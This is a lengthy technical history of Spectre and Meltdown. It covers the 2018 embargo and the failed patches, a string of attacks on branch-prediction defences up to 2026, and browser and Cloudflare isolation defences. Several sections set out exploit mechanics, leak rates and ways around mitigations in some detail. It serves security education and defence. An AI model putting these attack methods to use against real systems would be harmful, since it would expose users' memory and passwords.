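The members of Congress who questioned the embargo conceded in their letter, quoted in The Hill's *House Energy and Commerce demands answers on Spectre and Meltdown cyber flaws*, that attackers might use a flaw disclosed before the repairs were ready. That is a reason to keep flaws secret from the public for a time, but a much weaker reason to keep Red Hat's engineers from talking to SUSE's, since both companies already knew about the flaws and had the same kernel to repair.

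### How the patches gave the secret away

Linux developers discuss and publish their changes openly, so the embargo could hide the reason for KPTI but not the work. By mid-November, this unexplained work was attracting attention. The LWN.net article *KAISER*, written for Linux developers, described the patches as being on a "fast track" and mentioned rumours of undisclosed attacks. Ingo Molnar had written a similar separation of the kernel's memory in 2003 to give programs more address space, but it never entered the main version of Linux because it was too slow. One reader commented that he could not see why hiding kernel addresses had suddenly become worth so much processor time. Also in November, the Windows specialist Alex Ionescu noticed the same change in a test version of Windows.

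In late December Tom Lendacky of AMD asked for KPTI to be off by default on AMD processors. He explained that these processors do not let speculative reads reach data of a higher privilege level, which came close to describing Meltdown. *14th January 2018* (Willison, 2018) quotes a comment from The Verge that describes the Linux work as a security patch prepared "under pressure from a deadline". The Register published the story on 2 January, and Intel confirmed it the next day, six days before the planned announcement.

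### The repairs that failed

KPTI had gone through two months of open review by then, but the Spectre repairs for Linux had not. Gleixner counts three competing sets of patches, "all broken", and a discussion that led nowhere for lack of information. Ten days after the disclosure, he told his colleagues that those days had been worse than all the work on KPTI and asked them to rest over the weekend. The contrast suggests that telling the maintainers so late did damage, though Spectre was also the harder problem and developers had no prototype to start from.

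Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018) explain in *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* that repairing Spectre v2 on existing chips took new microcode as well as software changes such as retpolines. Intel's first version of the microcode made some computers restart without warning. Early reports concerned Haswell and Broadwell chips, but by 18 January there were reports of newer chips with the same problem. On 22 January Intel advised computer makers and cloud companies to stop installing the microcode. Within a week Microsoft issued an emergency Windows update that switched off the defence relying on it, which left computers that installed the update open to Spectre v2 again.

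Microsoft's January update left some older AMD computers unable to start. Microsoft suspended the update for those computers and blamed AMD documentation that did not match the hardware. Some antivirus programs and drivers also failed because they depended on the kernel and the running program sharing one address space.

The worst mistake was in the repair for 64-bit Windows 7. The kernel needs to edit the page tables, so Windows makes them available at an address in memory. The January update set the permission bit for that address wrongly, so any ordinary program could change its own page tables and give itself access to all of physical memory. The Swedish researcher Ulf Frisk, who published the flaw in March 2018, pointed out that exploiting it took only ordinary reads and writes, without speculative execution or timing. It was also much faster than Meltdown and let a program alter memory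 as well as read it. Microsoft fixed the flaw with another update at the end of March. Microsoft had known about the processor flaws since August 2017, so lack of notice is a poor excuse for the mistake.

Linux developers and chip makers changed how they worked together after January. Gleixner describes their cooperation on two more flaws made public in 2018, Speculative Store Bypass and L1 Terminal Fault, as "almost business as usual". The companies' lawyers wanted non-disclosure agreements, but the kernel community is not a formal body that can sign them, so the developers offered a written pledge of secrecy instead. The procedure in the Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* allows them to bring in further experts at any time during an embargo. They also needed encrypted mailing lists, and Gleixner wrote the software himself after finding that three out of ten messages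 broke the program he had tried.

### Luck or earlier research

Luck arguably played a part in the Meltdown repair. Lipp and colleagues on the Graz team describe KAISER's effect on Meltdown as "inadvertent", and the alternatives were poor. Disabling out-of-order execution would have made processors unbearably slow. Checking permissions before every fetch would also have slowed them considerably, and the researchers found no documentation on whether microcode could do this on existing chips. The timing was fortunate too, because if the Graz team had started a year later, the industry would have had to develop its most urgent repair from scratch.

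When the computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2018) wrote "I think we got lucky" in *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, he meant that the flaws could have been more damaging, and he expected worse ones to follow. He is sometimes quoted on the previous point, but he was making a different one.

The case for research is stronger on why the defence worked. Gruss and colleagues removed a condition that three timing attacks shared, rather than patching each attack separately. Meltdown needs the same condition. Removing it also stops undiscovered attacks that depend on it. The people overlapped as well, since Fogh had also commented on the KAISER paper.

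Engineers at Intel or Microsoft would probably have arrived at the same design on their own in the 216 days available. Molnar had separated the two address spaces in 2003, and Arm's processors already had separate registers for them. The Graz prototype saved the engineers time and showed that the slowdown, which had stalled earlier proposals, might be acceptable.

Spectre is the best test of the two explanations, because the same researchers had looked at the branch predictor and left it out of KAISER. Earlier work had produced a defence that the industry could use against Meltdown on the day of disclosure. For Spectre, it had produced only attacks, and the industry shipped microcode that it had to withdraw, despite seven months' notice. Luck affected the timing, but the Meltdown defence existed because researchers had spent four years attacking the boundary that Meltdown later broke.

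## Attack experiments on the branch-prediction defences

After the failures of January 2018, Intel issued new microcode, and most computers came to rely on a mix of retpolines and processor controls to stop Spectre v2. These defences either erase the branch-predictor state that an attacker has trained or keep it from affecting the protected code. Trujillo and Yan call both methods "neutralization" in their 2026 study *TONTOU*. Some defences apply it once, when a program enters the kernel, and others apply it just before each dangerous jump. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers bypassed nearly all of these defences, usually by finding a false assumption about the processor.

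### The retpoline, step by step

The retpoline uses the separate mechanism by which processors predict returns. When a program calls a function, the call instruction stores the address of the following instruction on the program's stack in memory, so that the program can return there afterwards. The processor also puts a copy in the return stack buffer, a short internal list. A return instruction is defined to take its address from memory, but that read takes time, so the processor predicts the address from the newest entry in the buffer and starts executing from there before the read finishes.

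A retpoline deliberately makes the two copies differ. Suppose the kernel wants to jump to a function at address 5000, and an attacker has trained the predictor to expect a gadget at address 9000. An ordinary indirect jump could send the processor transiently to 9000. With retpolines, the compiler replaces that jump with the following steps:

1. A call instruction jumps a few bytes ahead. The instruction after the call is at address 1004, so the processor stores 1004 both on the stack in memory and in the return stack buffer.
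2. The program overwrites the copy in memory with 5000. The return stack buffer still holds 1004.
3. The program executes a return. The processor predicts 1004 and transiently runs the code there, an endless loop that does nothing useful.
4. The real address, 5000, arrives from memory. The processor abandons the loop and continues at 5000.

The processor does not use the attacker's prediction of 9000 here. Retpolines also prevent the program from benefiting from correct predictions, which slows it somewhat. They are safe only if the processor always predicts returns from the return stack buffer and nothing changes the buffer's newest entry between the call and the return.

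AMD at first recommended a simpler version of the retpoline, which placed an instruction before each indirect jump to delay the jump until its destination was known. According to Trujillo and Yan, this was not enough, and AMD adopted the regular retpoline as well.

### Four controls in the processor

IBRS (indirect branch restricted speculation) stops predictions learned from ordinary programs from steering indirect jumps in the kernel. In its first form, the kernel had to activate it on every entry. Newer Intel processors have enhanced IBRS (eIBRS), which the kernel can turn on once and leave on, and AMD has an equivalent called Automatic IBRS. These controls rely on the processor to label each prediction with the right privilege level. They also treat predictions learned from the kernel itself as harmless.

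IBPB (indirect branch predictor barrier) is a command that flushes the predictor. An operating system can issue it when switching from one program to another, so that the first can't influence the second. This works only if the flush is complete and the attacker can't retrain the predictor afterwards.

Many processor cores run two threads at once. Oracle explains that these threads may share an indirect-branch predictor, so that one can control predictions in the other. STIBP (single thread indirect branch predictors) prevents this. It doesn't erase what an earlier program left behind on the same thread, so systems also need IBPB.

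### 2022 to 2024: returns, branch history and the barrier

Retbleed (2022) showed that returns were not safe. The return stack buffer is small, with only 16 entries on AMD's Zen 1 and Zen 2 chips when both threads of a core are active. If a program makes more nested calls than the buffer can hold, the buffer is empty before the last returns run. The affected Intel chips then fall back on other predictors, which an attacker can train. On AMD chips, the attacker doesn't have to empty the buffer, because a false entry in the branch target buffer, the main table of branch destinations, can override it.

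Trujillo and Yan describe the repairs. One for Intel chips tracks how deeply calls are nested and refills the buffer before it runs empty. AMD's repair, called jmp2ret, replaces every return in the kernel with a jump to a single shared return. The kernel cleans the predictor's entry for that return each time a program enters the kernel.

Branch History Injection, also from 2022, got around eIBRS. To predict an indirect jump, a processor combines the jump's address with a summary of recently executed branches, called the branch history, and uses the result to choose an entry in its prediction table. eIBRS separated the kernel's entries from those of ordinary programs, but the history carried over when a program entered the kernel. An attacker could therefore execute a chosen series of branches before entering the kernel and make it use the wrong one of its own entries. The kernel then jumped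 transiently to an address that it used at other times but that was wrong at that point.

The attack read kernel memory at 160 bytes a second on Intel chips with eIBRS, so separating privilege levels was not enough to prevent it. It depended on eBPF, which lets users load small, checked programs into the Linux kernel and which Horn had used for Spectre v1. Blocking ordinary users from eBPF seemed to be enough to stop the attack.

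Inception broke AMD's jmp2ret in 2023. A processor predicts whether there is a branch at an address before it decodes the instruction there. If an attacker plants a false prediction of a call, the processor adds an entry to the return stack buffer before decoding shows that there was no call. Inception uses a chain of these falsely predicted calls to fill the buffer with an address of the attacker's choice while the kernel is already running. jmp2ret cleans the predictor on entry to the kernel, which is too early to prevent this. AMD therefore replaced it with saferet, which makes a harmless call immediately before each return, much as a retpoline does.

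The repair for Branch History Injection failed in 2024. It was based on the assumption that without eBPF an attacker would find no suitable gadget in the kernel. Many search tools had looked for gadgets that fit a few standard patterns, but a more thorough tool, InSpectre Gadget, found others. An exploit built with these gadgets worked on Linux without loading any code into the kernel and leaked 3.5 kilobytes a second, about 22 times the rate of the 2022 attack. Intel then recommended clearing the branch history with a short software loop on each entry to the kernel or, on newer chips, using a hardware control called BHI_DIS_S.

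Post-barrier attacks, also from 2024, tested the assumption that IBPB flushes all stored predictions. On some Intel chips, return predictions survived the barrier, and a program could use them to attack another that ran after it. Flushing everything is difficult partly because a processor keeps predictions in many places, and any that the barrier misses remain available to an attacker. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, from grsecurity, a company that hardens Linux against attacks, describes separate branch target buffers and history-based tables on Intel processors.

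### 2025: three failures of separation

Branch Privilege Injection is an attack from ETH Zurich. According to the abstract quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Compromising Spectre v2 HW Mitigations By Exploiting BPRC (ETH Zurich)*, modern predictors associate each prediction with a privilege level. On Intel processors, the predictor's updates lag behind the instructions that cause them. If a program enters the kernel during that delay, the processor can label the program's prediction as the kernel's. Intel's separation of predictions by privilege level failed because it relied on updates arriving in order.

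*Training Solo*, a paper from the VUSec security group at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, then showed that even perfect separation of predictions between privilege levels would not be enough. The attacker uses permitted requests to make the kernel execute one branch, and the resulting prediction misleads another branch in the kernel. Both branches run at the same privilege level, so the separation does not stop the attack.

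While testing this idea, VUSec also found two hardware faults that let direct branches, whose destination is fixed in the instruction, train the predictions for indirect ones. Using one of these faults, Indirect Target Selection, the group read kernel memory at 17 kilobytes a second. That rate is better evidence of the fault's severity than of the speed of self-training on a chip without it. Intel's response included a new instruction that acts as a barrier for branch history, and advice to clear the history after running certain small programs inside the kernel.

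In the third failure, VMScape, Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, also at ETH Zurich, found that the predictor in every AMD Zen processor, up to and including Zen 5, did not distinguish a guest virtual machine from its host. Recent Intel chips separated the two better, but not completely. The security company Kaspersky reports that the attack read the host's memory at 32 bytes a second on a Zen 4 chip, from a virtual machine with default settings. Horn's 2017 attack had read host memory from a guest nearly 50 times faster, on an Intel machine with no defences against Spectre.

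### Interrupt Injection

AMD's saferet leaves very little time between cleaning the return stack buffer and using it. On Zen 2 the gap is two instructions (six bytes of code), which typically take tens of nanoseconds to run, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT found a way to run other code in that gap.

Any Linux program can set a timer with nanosecond precision. When the timer expires, the processor stops what it is doing, even inside the kernel, runs kernel code called the interrupt handler, and then resumes. The defences' designers had assumed that interrupts would at most add noise. In Interrupt Injection, the attacker plants the imaginary calls from Inception so that they take effect in the handler. The attacker then times an interrupt to arrive just after saferet has put a harmless address in the buffer. The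 handler runs, the imaginary calls fill the buffer again, and the interrupted return goes transiently to the attacker's gadget.

Trujillo and Yan could make an interrupt arrive during a chosen system call in up to 97% of attempts on Zen 2. To make it land in the six-byte gap, they kept removing those instructions from the cache, which forced the processor to wait for them. Between 5% and 12% of their attempts then landed in the gap, and in about 2% they also controlled the registers the gadget needed.

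One complete exploit targeted a Zen 2 machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, a recent Linux kernel and all the default defences. It first found the kernel's randomised location, succeeding in all ten attempts with a median time of about nine minutes. It then read 4,096 bytes of random test data at 5.47 bytes a second, with an average accuracy of 91.97%. Copying the whole memory at that rate would take more than 90 years, so the program searched for the system's password file instead. It located the file in 5 of 10 attempts, which took 18 minutes on average. Once the file is located, an attacker can read the hashed root password, the scrambled form in which Linux stores it.

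In a smaller test on four processors, the researchers added their own module to the kernel, with a suitable gadget and a branch to attack, and counted how often the processor ran the gadget transiently. The rate was 0.75% on Zen 2, 0.22% on Intel's Arrow Lake, 0.037% on Intel's older Cascade Lake Refresh and zero on Zen 4. They also made the gadget's data unavailable whenever an interrupt had occurred. The signal disappeared, which confirmed that the interrupts were the cause.

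On Intel chips, the attack doesn't need the planted calls. The interrupt handler leaves a similar branch history each time it runs. If an interrupt arrives before a training jump and another before the jump under attack, the two histories can match, and the processor reuses the first jump's destination for the second. The hardware control BHI_DIS_S failed to prevent this on Arrow Lake but prevented it completely on the older Raptor Lake. Trujillo and Yan suspect that Intel implemented the control differently in the two generations.

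The Hacker News reports that AMD's bulletin of 6 August 2026 lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, but adds that researchers had demonstrated the problem only on Zen 1 and Zen 2. Including Zen 3 and Zen 4 is a reasonable precaution. On Zen 4, Inception did not change the newest entry in the return stack buffer, which is the only entry saferet uses. But when Trujillo and Yan added extra returns to use up the newest entries, Zen 4 mispredicted as well. Later research found that Inception could corrupt the whole buffer on Zen 3 and Zen 4 if the imaginary jump followed a certain type of instruction. An attacker who found such an instruction in the interrupt handler might be able to make the attack work on those chips too.

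### Branch Target Reuse

In September 2026 VUSec and researchers at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Italy published an attack on code that changes while the computer is running. Browsers, some programming languages and the Linux kernel contain just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which turn a program into machine instructions shortly before it runs. When a program is no longer needed, the compiler can reuse its memory for another. The processor makes sure not to officially execute the old instructions, but it may keep the old predictions.

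VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) describes an exploit for classic BPF (cBPF), the predecessor of eBPF, which ordinary Linux users can still use. The attacker loads a small filter program into the kernel and runs it, so the branch predictor records where it starts. The attacker then replaces the filter with a second one in the same memory. When the kernel jumps to the new filter, the processor predicts the old starting point, which now falls in the middle of an instruction.

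On Intel and AMD chips, instructions vary in length, so the same bytes can form different instructions if the processor starts reading them partway through. The attacker chooses numbers in the second filter that are harmless as data but form a gadget when the processor reads them as instructions. The kernel checks each filter when a user loads it, but the check is designed on the assumption that the filter will run from its official starting point.

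The exploit leaked 8 bytes a second on modern Intel chips with all default defences enabled. Because the leak was so slow, the exploit followed the kernel's list of running programs to the one that held the root password's hash. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that this took three to five minutes. Linux also has an optional defence, constant blinding, which disguises the numbers in a filter. The researchers got around it by hiding the gadget in the distances of jump instructions, and Desde Linux's *BTR* reports that this version leaked 10 bytes a second.

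VUSec says that its exploit's rate of 8 bytes a second "may sound slow" and explains how the exploit avoids reading more than it needs. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* reports much higher rates, 5.7 and 5.4 kilobytes a second on two Intel designs, but VUSec's own account is more credible. At 8 bytes a second, the exploit would read about 2,400 bytes in five minutes, which is consistent with a search that follows a few addresses to a password hash.

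According to Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR*, all the Intel, AMD and Arm processors the researchers tested kept stale predictions, but the complete exploits ran only on Intel machines. In Firefox, VUSec observed that stale predictions survived long enough to use and estimated that an attack could leak tens of bytes a second, but it did not build a working browser attack. In Oracle's GraalVM, which runs programs in several languages, the attack could skip an instruction that keeps untrusted code inside its own memory, but GraalVM's background activity replaced the stale predictions before the researchers could exploit them.

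The Linux kernel now uses an indirect branch prediction barrier (IBPB) to flush predictions on all cores when a filter reuses memory that held earlier filter code. It tries to avoid such reuse because flushing is slow. Linux developers added this fix in July, almost three months before the announcement. Oracle chose to randomise where GraalVM puts its compiled code.

### Faulty implementations and faulty ideas

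*SpecIBT* (2026), a paper on a formally verified defence, attributes many successful attacks to implementation mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, and vague or optimistic assumptions. New microcode or a corrected chip may be enough to fix an implementation mistake, but a defence based on a flawed idea will fail even on a chip that implements it correctly.

| Attack and date | Assumption it broke | Chips | Demonstrated leak | Main repair |
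|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retbleed, 2022 | Returns are safe | Intel, AMD | Kernel memory | Refilled return stack (Intel), jmp2ret (AMD) |
| Branch History Injection, 2022 | Separating privilege levels is enough | Intel, Arm | 160 bytes/s on Intel | No eBPF for ordinary users |
| Inception, 2023 | Predictions cleaned on kernel entry stay clean | AMD Zen 1 to 4 | Kernel memory | saferet |
| Native Linux exploit, 2024 | The kernel has no usable gadget without eBPF | Intel | 3.5 kB/s | Clearing or isolating branch history |
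| Post-barrier attacks, 2024 | IBPB flushes everything | Intel, AMD | Another program's memory on Intel | Microcode and kernel updates |
| Branch Privilege Injection, 2025 | Predictor updates arrive in order | Intel | Kernel memory | Microcode update |
| Training Solo, 2025 | Perfect separation is enough | Intel | 17 kB/s, using a hardware fault | History barrier, microcode and kernel updates |
| VMScape, 2025 | The predictor separates guest and host | AMD Zen 1 to 5, some Intel | 32 bytes/s on Zen 4 | IBPB after leaving a virtual machine |
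| Interrupt Injection, August 2026 | Nothing hostile runs between cleaning and use | AMD Zen 2 and 4, Intel Cascade Lake and Arrow Lake | 5.47 bytes/s on Zen 2 | Linux change to saferet |
| Branch Target Reuse, September 2026 | Predictions match the code now in memory | Intel, AMD, Arm | 8 bytes/s on Intel | IBPB when filters reuse memory |

Branch Privilege Injection clearly exploits a faulty implementation. Labelling predictions by privilege level would have stopped it if the processor had always attached the right label. The return predictions that survived IBPB on Intel chips, and the direct branches that trained indirect ones, are also implementation faults. VMScape is harder to classify because the AMD predictor had no separate labels for guest and host. Adding them would fix the problem while keeping separation as the method of defence.

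Training Solo's self-training attacks are the clearest evidence that separation is not enough, since they work even if it is flawless. Interrupt Injection also challenges more than AMD's particular code, because some time always passes between cleaning a predictor and using it. Cleaning the predictor again after each interrupt could work on AMD chips. But Trujillo and Yan warn that on Intel chips, clearing the history with the software loop would probably make the attack more reliable, because it would leave the same history every time. Blocking interrupts throughout the kernel would make the computer respond too slowly.

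The current fix for Branch Target Reuse depends on software detecting each reuse of memory. *Новая разновидность проблемы Spectre v2 угрожает процессорам Intel, AMD и Arm* (2026), in the Russian magazine Хакер, reports the researchers' conclusion that only hardware changes can eliminate this class of attack, because today's processors can't keep the predictor constantly synchronized with changing code.

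Retbleed and Inception fall between the two kinds. The retpoline and jmp2ret worked as intended, but they relied on details of branch prediction that the instruction set does not guarantee. Software can't reliably protect a security boundary if its developers have to infer how the processor behaves on either side.

### The vendors' replies

AMD and Intel learned of Interrupt Injection on 5 February 2026, six months before the public did, and both confirmed the behaviour. AMD engineers wrote a Linux patch, dated 2 June, that makes the kernel continue after an interrupt as though the saferet sequence had already finished, so the dangerous return never runs. AMD's bulletin attributes the problem to the way Linux implements saferet. The Hacker News notes that the bulletin gives no patch, kernel version or standard vulnerability number, which makes it hard for administrators to check whether their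 machines have the fix.

Intel paid the researchers a bonus but decided no new defence was necessary, because practical use of the attack "depends on many factors". It considers the behaviour covered by its existing guidance. The Hacker News found no mention of interrupts in the current version of that guidance, from May 2025. Trujillo and Yan say that the default defences in Linux do not prevent the attack on Intel chips. Arm replied that it does not actively protect against this type of leak, and told The Hacker News that an attacker would not gain direct control over the predicted destination.

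The hardware makers left the repair of Branch Target Reuse to software developers, telling VUSec that processors already offer suitable controls, such as IBPB. That is true, but the developers of every JIT compiler then have to know when to use these controls and accept the slowdown.

Intel also says it has seen no complete attack on its processors in real use. A laboratory exploit shows that a boundary can fail on a particular chip with particular software, which is enough to refute a claim that the boundary always holds. It doesn't show how often attackers would succeed, because the researchers choose the machine and the target and can repeat an attack until it works. Outside the laboratory, an attacker first needs a way to run code on the victim's computer. Linuxiac makes this point about Branch Target Reuse, and notes that the exploit obtains a password hash, which the attacker still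 has to crack.

The lack of an Intel exploit is weak evidence that Intel's chips are safe. Interrupt Injection has produced mispredictions on two Intel designs, but only with a gadget that the researchers had added to the kernel. To read secrets from an unmodified system, they would need to find a gadget already there. They told The Hacker News that they believe such an attack is possible, because earlier studies have found suitable gadgets in the kernel. The first fix for Branch History Injection also relied on attackers not finding a gadget, and it lasted two years.

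## Attack experiments on web browser defences

An attacker can put a gadget in a malicious web page, because the browser's JIT compiler turns the page's JavaScript into machine instructions. Attacking the kernel usually requires finding a gadget in code that someone else wrote.

In early 2018, browsers used several processes but often ran code from one website in the same process as data from others, as *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains. Within that process, only software checks, known as the same-origin policy, separated one site's data from another's. Microsoft researchers showed that the new attacks could get past these checks, according to a January security advisory from Mozilla (2018), the maker of Firefox. Code on a malicious page could read data from other sites or private data belonging to the browser itself.

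A Spectre attack in a browser has to leak a secret into the cache and then recover it by timing memory accesses. Browser makers could make the browser's clocks less precise, prevent the leak or move the secrets to another process. They tried all three, starting with the clocks because they could change them within days.

### Coarser clocks

JavaScript cannot read the processor's cycle counter. The most precise clock built into the browser, `performance.now()`, had a resolution of about 5 microseconds, over a thousand times longer than the difference in access time between two levels of the cache. But pages could build a better clock with SharedArrayBuffer, a feature that lets several threads use the same memory. Mozilla describes how one thread adds to a shared number in a tight loop while another reads it as a clock with nanosecond resolution.

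On 3 January 2018, Mozilla's *Mitigations landing for new class of timing attack* (2018) announced that Firefox would reduce the resolution of `performance.now()` to 20 microseconds and disable SharedArrayBuffer. The Firefox version with these changes came out the next day. Microsoft also chose 20 microseconds for its Edge browser and added up to 20 microseconds of jitter, a random error in each reading, according to a statement quoted in Mozilla's bug tracker. Chrome made its timer coarser still, going from 5 microseconds to 100, and also added jitter. The team behind V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, recalls that the browser makers agreed to withdraw SharedArrayBuffer everywhere at once, an unprecedented step for a feature already in use.

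Mozilla called its changes partial and short-term. *Fantastic Timers and Where to Find Them*, a study of browser clocks published before Spectre became public, had concluded that reducing the clocks' resolution "does not mitigate any attack".

An attacker can detect a time difference smaller than a clock's tick by repeating the leak. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a three-gigahertz processor that takes 3 cycles to read from the nearest cache level and 12 to read from the next, a difference of 9 cycles, or 3 nanoseconds. A clock that ticks every 1,000 nanoseconds is usually too coarse to show this difference. But if the attacker repeats the leak and the read 334 times before looking at the clock, the differences add up to 334 × 3 = 1,002 nanoseconds, more than one tick. The table applies the same calculation to the browsers' clocks. Its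 last column assumes, for illustration, that each repetition takes one microsecond.

| Clock resolution | Repetitions per bit | Bits leaked per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 334 | about 3,000 |
| 5 microseconds (before January 2018) | 1,667 | 600 |
| 20 microseconds (Firefox, Edge) | 6,667 | 150 |
| 100 microseconds (Chrome) | 33,334 | 30 |

Chrome's change makes the attack 20 times slower in this example, but the attacker still gets every bit. Jitter doesn't help much. It affects only the clock readings at the start and end of a run, so the attacker can add repetitions until the timing difference exceeds the error, or average several runs. Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on V8, argue mathematically that coarsening the clock can slow a leak but not stop it.

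Experimental results matched the calculations. The V8 team built gadgets that used many cache lines at once and produced timing differences of up to 600 microseconds, or six ticks of Chrome's new clock. In June 2018, the research group Aleph Security (2018) overcame browsers' timing defences, although the defences seriously slowed its attack.

### Defences in the compiler

V8's developers also tried to stop the leak itself by changing the machine code that V8 generates. They first inserted an instruction at every critical branch to halt speculation, and used retpolines for indirect jumps. These changes made programs in Octane, a JavaScript benchmark, take two to three times as long.

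Their second method allowed speculation but zeroed any value read on the wrong path. The compiler reserves one register, which the developers called the poison, and keeps it at 1 while the program is on the correct path. At each branch, the generated code multiplies the poison by the branch's condition, which is 1 if the check succeeded and 0 if it failed. It then multiplies every value read from memory by the poison. If a page tricks the processor into running past a failed bounds check and reading a secret byte with the value 83, the poison becomes 0, because the multiplication uses the actual condition and not the processor's guess. The result is 83 × 0 = 0, so the cache reveals nothing about the secret. This method slowed Octane by less than 20%. V8's *Untrusted code mitigations* describes the compiler defences as on by default.

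In 2019 the V8 team explained why it no longer relied on software defences against Spectre. One reason was that ordinary bugs in V8 took priority, because they could let an attacker take over the process, while Spectre only let an attacker read from it. The defences also added complicated code that might contain bugs of its own. They were hard to test, and at least once a later compiler optimisation accidentally undid an important one.

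More money and staff might have overcome those objections, but not the problem of Speculative Store Bypass, also known as variant 4. In this variant, the processor guesses that a read does not depend on an earlier, unfinished write. The team judged it infeasible to stop in software, even after what it called a heroic effort by Apple's engineers. Leaving just one kind of guess unprotected was enough to let a web page read everything in its process.

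### One process per site

The remaining option was to move secrets out of an attacker's reach. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (2018), from the open-source project behind Chrome, assumes that any active code can read all the memory of the process it runs in. Site isolation therefore puts pages from different websites in separate operating-system processes. A page can still mount a Spectre attack on its own process, but that process should no longer contain other sites' data.

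Like KAISER, site isolation began as a defence against something else. Chrome's developers had been working on it for years to contain ordinary software bugs. Google (2018) reported in July that Chrome 67 had site isolation turned on for 99% of desktop users, with the other 1% left without it for comparison. The extra processes raised Chrome's memory use by about 10 to 13%. Phones have less memory, so Chrome 77 for Android isolated only sites where users enter passwords, as Chromium's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) describes.

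Putting each site in a separate process does not protect data that a hostile page can load into its own process. Web pages may include pictures from any site, so a hostile page can name a private document on a bank's site as the source of a picture. The browser would fetch the document and find that it was not a picture, but by then the document would be in the hostile page's process. Chrome's cross-origin read blocking inspects such responses and withholds web pages and common data formats from the requesting page's process. In May 2018 it did not cover real pictures, video, fonts, scripts or PDF files, because pages legitimately load many of these from other sites.

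Another gap is that different origins within the same site may share a process. A site here is a registered domain together with the scheme, such as https, so `mail.example.com` and `blog.example.com` belong to the same site even though the same-origin policy treats them as different origins. Separating every origin would break pages that use an old feature, `document.domain`, to share data with other parts of their site.

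A browser also cannot protect the boundary between processes by itself. Chromium's developers did not plan defences against attacks across that boundary, because only the hardware, its microcode and the operating system can stop them. Site isolation therefore depends on the branch-prediction defences, which the post-barrier attacks of 2024 bypassed on some Intel chips.

Isolation let browser makers restore the features they had withdrawn. Mozilla and other web standards writers designed two headers, which are short declarations that a site sends with a page. One separates the page from windows that other sites open. The other makes the browser refuse any outside resource whose owner has not consented to its use there. A page that sends both headers regains access to SharedArrayBuffer and the most precise clock. The headers are voluntary because billions of existing sites could not be rewritten.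 Firefox also has an emergency switch that stops threads with shared memory from running at the same time, so attackers can't use them to improvise a clock but sites can still share memory between threads.

### Attacks on browsers after isolation

In March 2021, two Google security engineers published a web page that demonstrated Spectre in the visitor's browser (Röttger and Janc, 2021). It read memory at one kilobyte per second in Chrome 88 on an Intel Skylake chip, and it worked on other processors, including Apple's M1, without major changes.

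Röttger and Janc's main advance was a way to amplify one leak instead of repeating it. A cache stores lines in small groups, and when a group is full, the processor discards a line that it has not used recently. They found a sequence of reads whose speed depends on whether the line chosen by the secret is in the group. If it is absent, the attacker's other lines all fit and every read is fast. If it is present, the group is one place short and the attacker's lines keep pushing one another out, which slows the reads. A web page can read the secret once, then continue the sequence until the delay is long enough to measure with a coarse clock.

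The two engineers also tested other versions. One read 8 kilobytes a second with a 5-microsecond clock, and another read 60 bytes a second with a clock of one millisecond or worse. The second clock was at least 200 times coarser, and the leak was about 133 times slower. The comparison is rough because the programs differed in other ways, but it fits the view that a coarser clock slows an attack in proportion without stopping it.

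The demonstration read part of the memory of the page's own process. It did not break site isolation or try to obtain another site's data. Spook.js, a later and more dangerous attack, could read the whole address space of its process. It also exploited the difference between sites and origins. According to the news site The Record, Chrome did not separate `attacker.example.com` from `login.example.com`, so someone allowed to publish pages on one subdomain could read data from another. Google knew about this, but separating subdomains would have broken about 13.4% of websites. Spook.js also recovered usernames and passwords from a password manager's browser extension.

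The evidence from Spook.js is weaker for AMD chips. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Spook.js experiments on those chips used a special instruction to clear the cache, on the assumption that an attacker could clear it perfectly. JavaScript has no such instruction, so an attacker would need to find a slower substitute.

Apple's newer chips try to predict data as well as branches. Schwarzl and colleagues recount how two attacks in 2025, SLAP and FLOP, exploited this on M2 and M3 processors to read sensitive data from Safari and Chrome. Safari had already been the target of the iLeakage attack in 2023. Data prediction also undermines the reasoning behind V8's poison register, because multiplying by the actual condition protects a secret only if the processor waits for that condition instead of predicting it.

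Browsers now differ mainly in how finely they divide sites among processes. According to Chromium, desktop Chrome has had site isolation on by default since version 67, and other browsers built on Chromium share its design. Chrome on iPhones was an exception in 2018 because it used Apple's browser engine and relied on Apple's defences. Firefox added site isolation later, through Project Fission. In 2021 Röttger and Janc still advised sites with very sensitive data to send both headers to be sure of a separate process in Chrome and Firefox. Firefox may also be vulnerable to Branch Target Reuse.

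### Many customers in one process

Cloudflare runs servers close to internet users around the world. Unlike the browser makers, it runs JavaScript from thousands of customers of its Workers service in one process, with only V8's software checks separating them. Cloudflare's *Security model* explains that giving each customer a process would drastically reduce the number of customers the company could serve.

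Cloudflare tried to remove the clock more completely than a browser can. The time available to a customer's program advances only when the program communicates with the outside. Programs also get no shared memory or second thread. But a program can still get the time from another computer before and after a leak. In an earlier test that Cloudflare helped conduct, such an attack read 120 bits an hour.

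Cloudflare responded with Dynamic Process Isolation, which uses counters in the processor to look for signs of Spectre, such as frequent wrong guesses about branches, and moves each suspicious program into its own process. The paper *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) acknowledged that no complete defence against Spectre was known, and presented the aim as making an attack require too much effort to be worthwhile.

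Schwarzl and colleagues, from Cloudflare and the University of Edinburgh, tested that system on Cloudflare's live servers with all its defences active. They wrote both the attacking program and the victim, so they read no customer's data. Getting the two into the same process was easy, because Cloudflare's scheduler usually started the victim in the attacker's process when the attacker requested the victim's web address. The attacker kept a connection open to a timer program on the same machine to use as a clock, and used Röttger and Janc's amplification to make each leak last long enough to time.

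The attack read up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the earlier rate, and recovered a login token that the researchers had placed in the victim's memory. A 200-character token contains 1,600 bits and would take about two and a quarter minutes to read at the new rate, compared with more than 13 hours at the old one.

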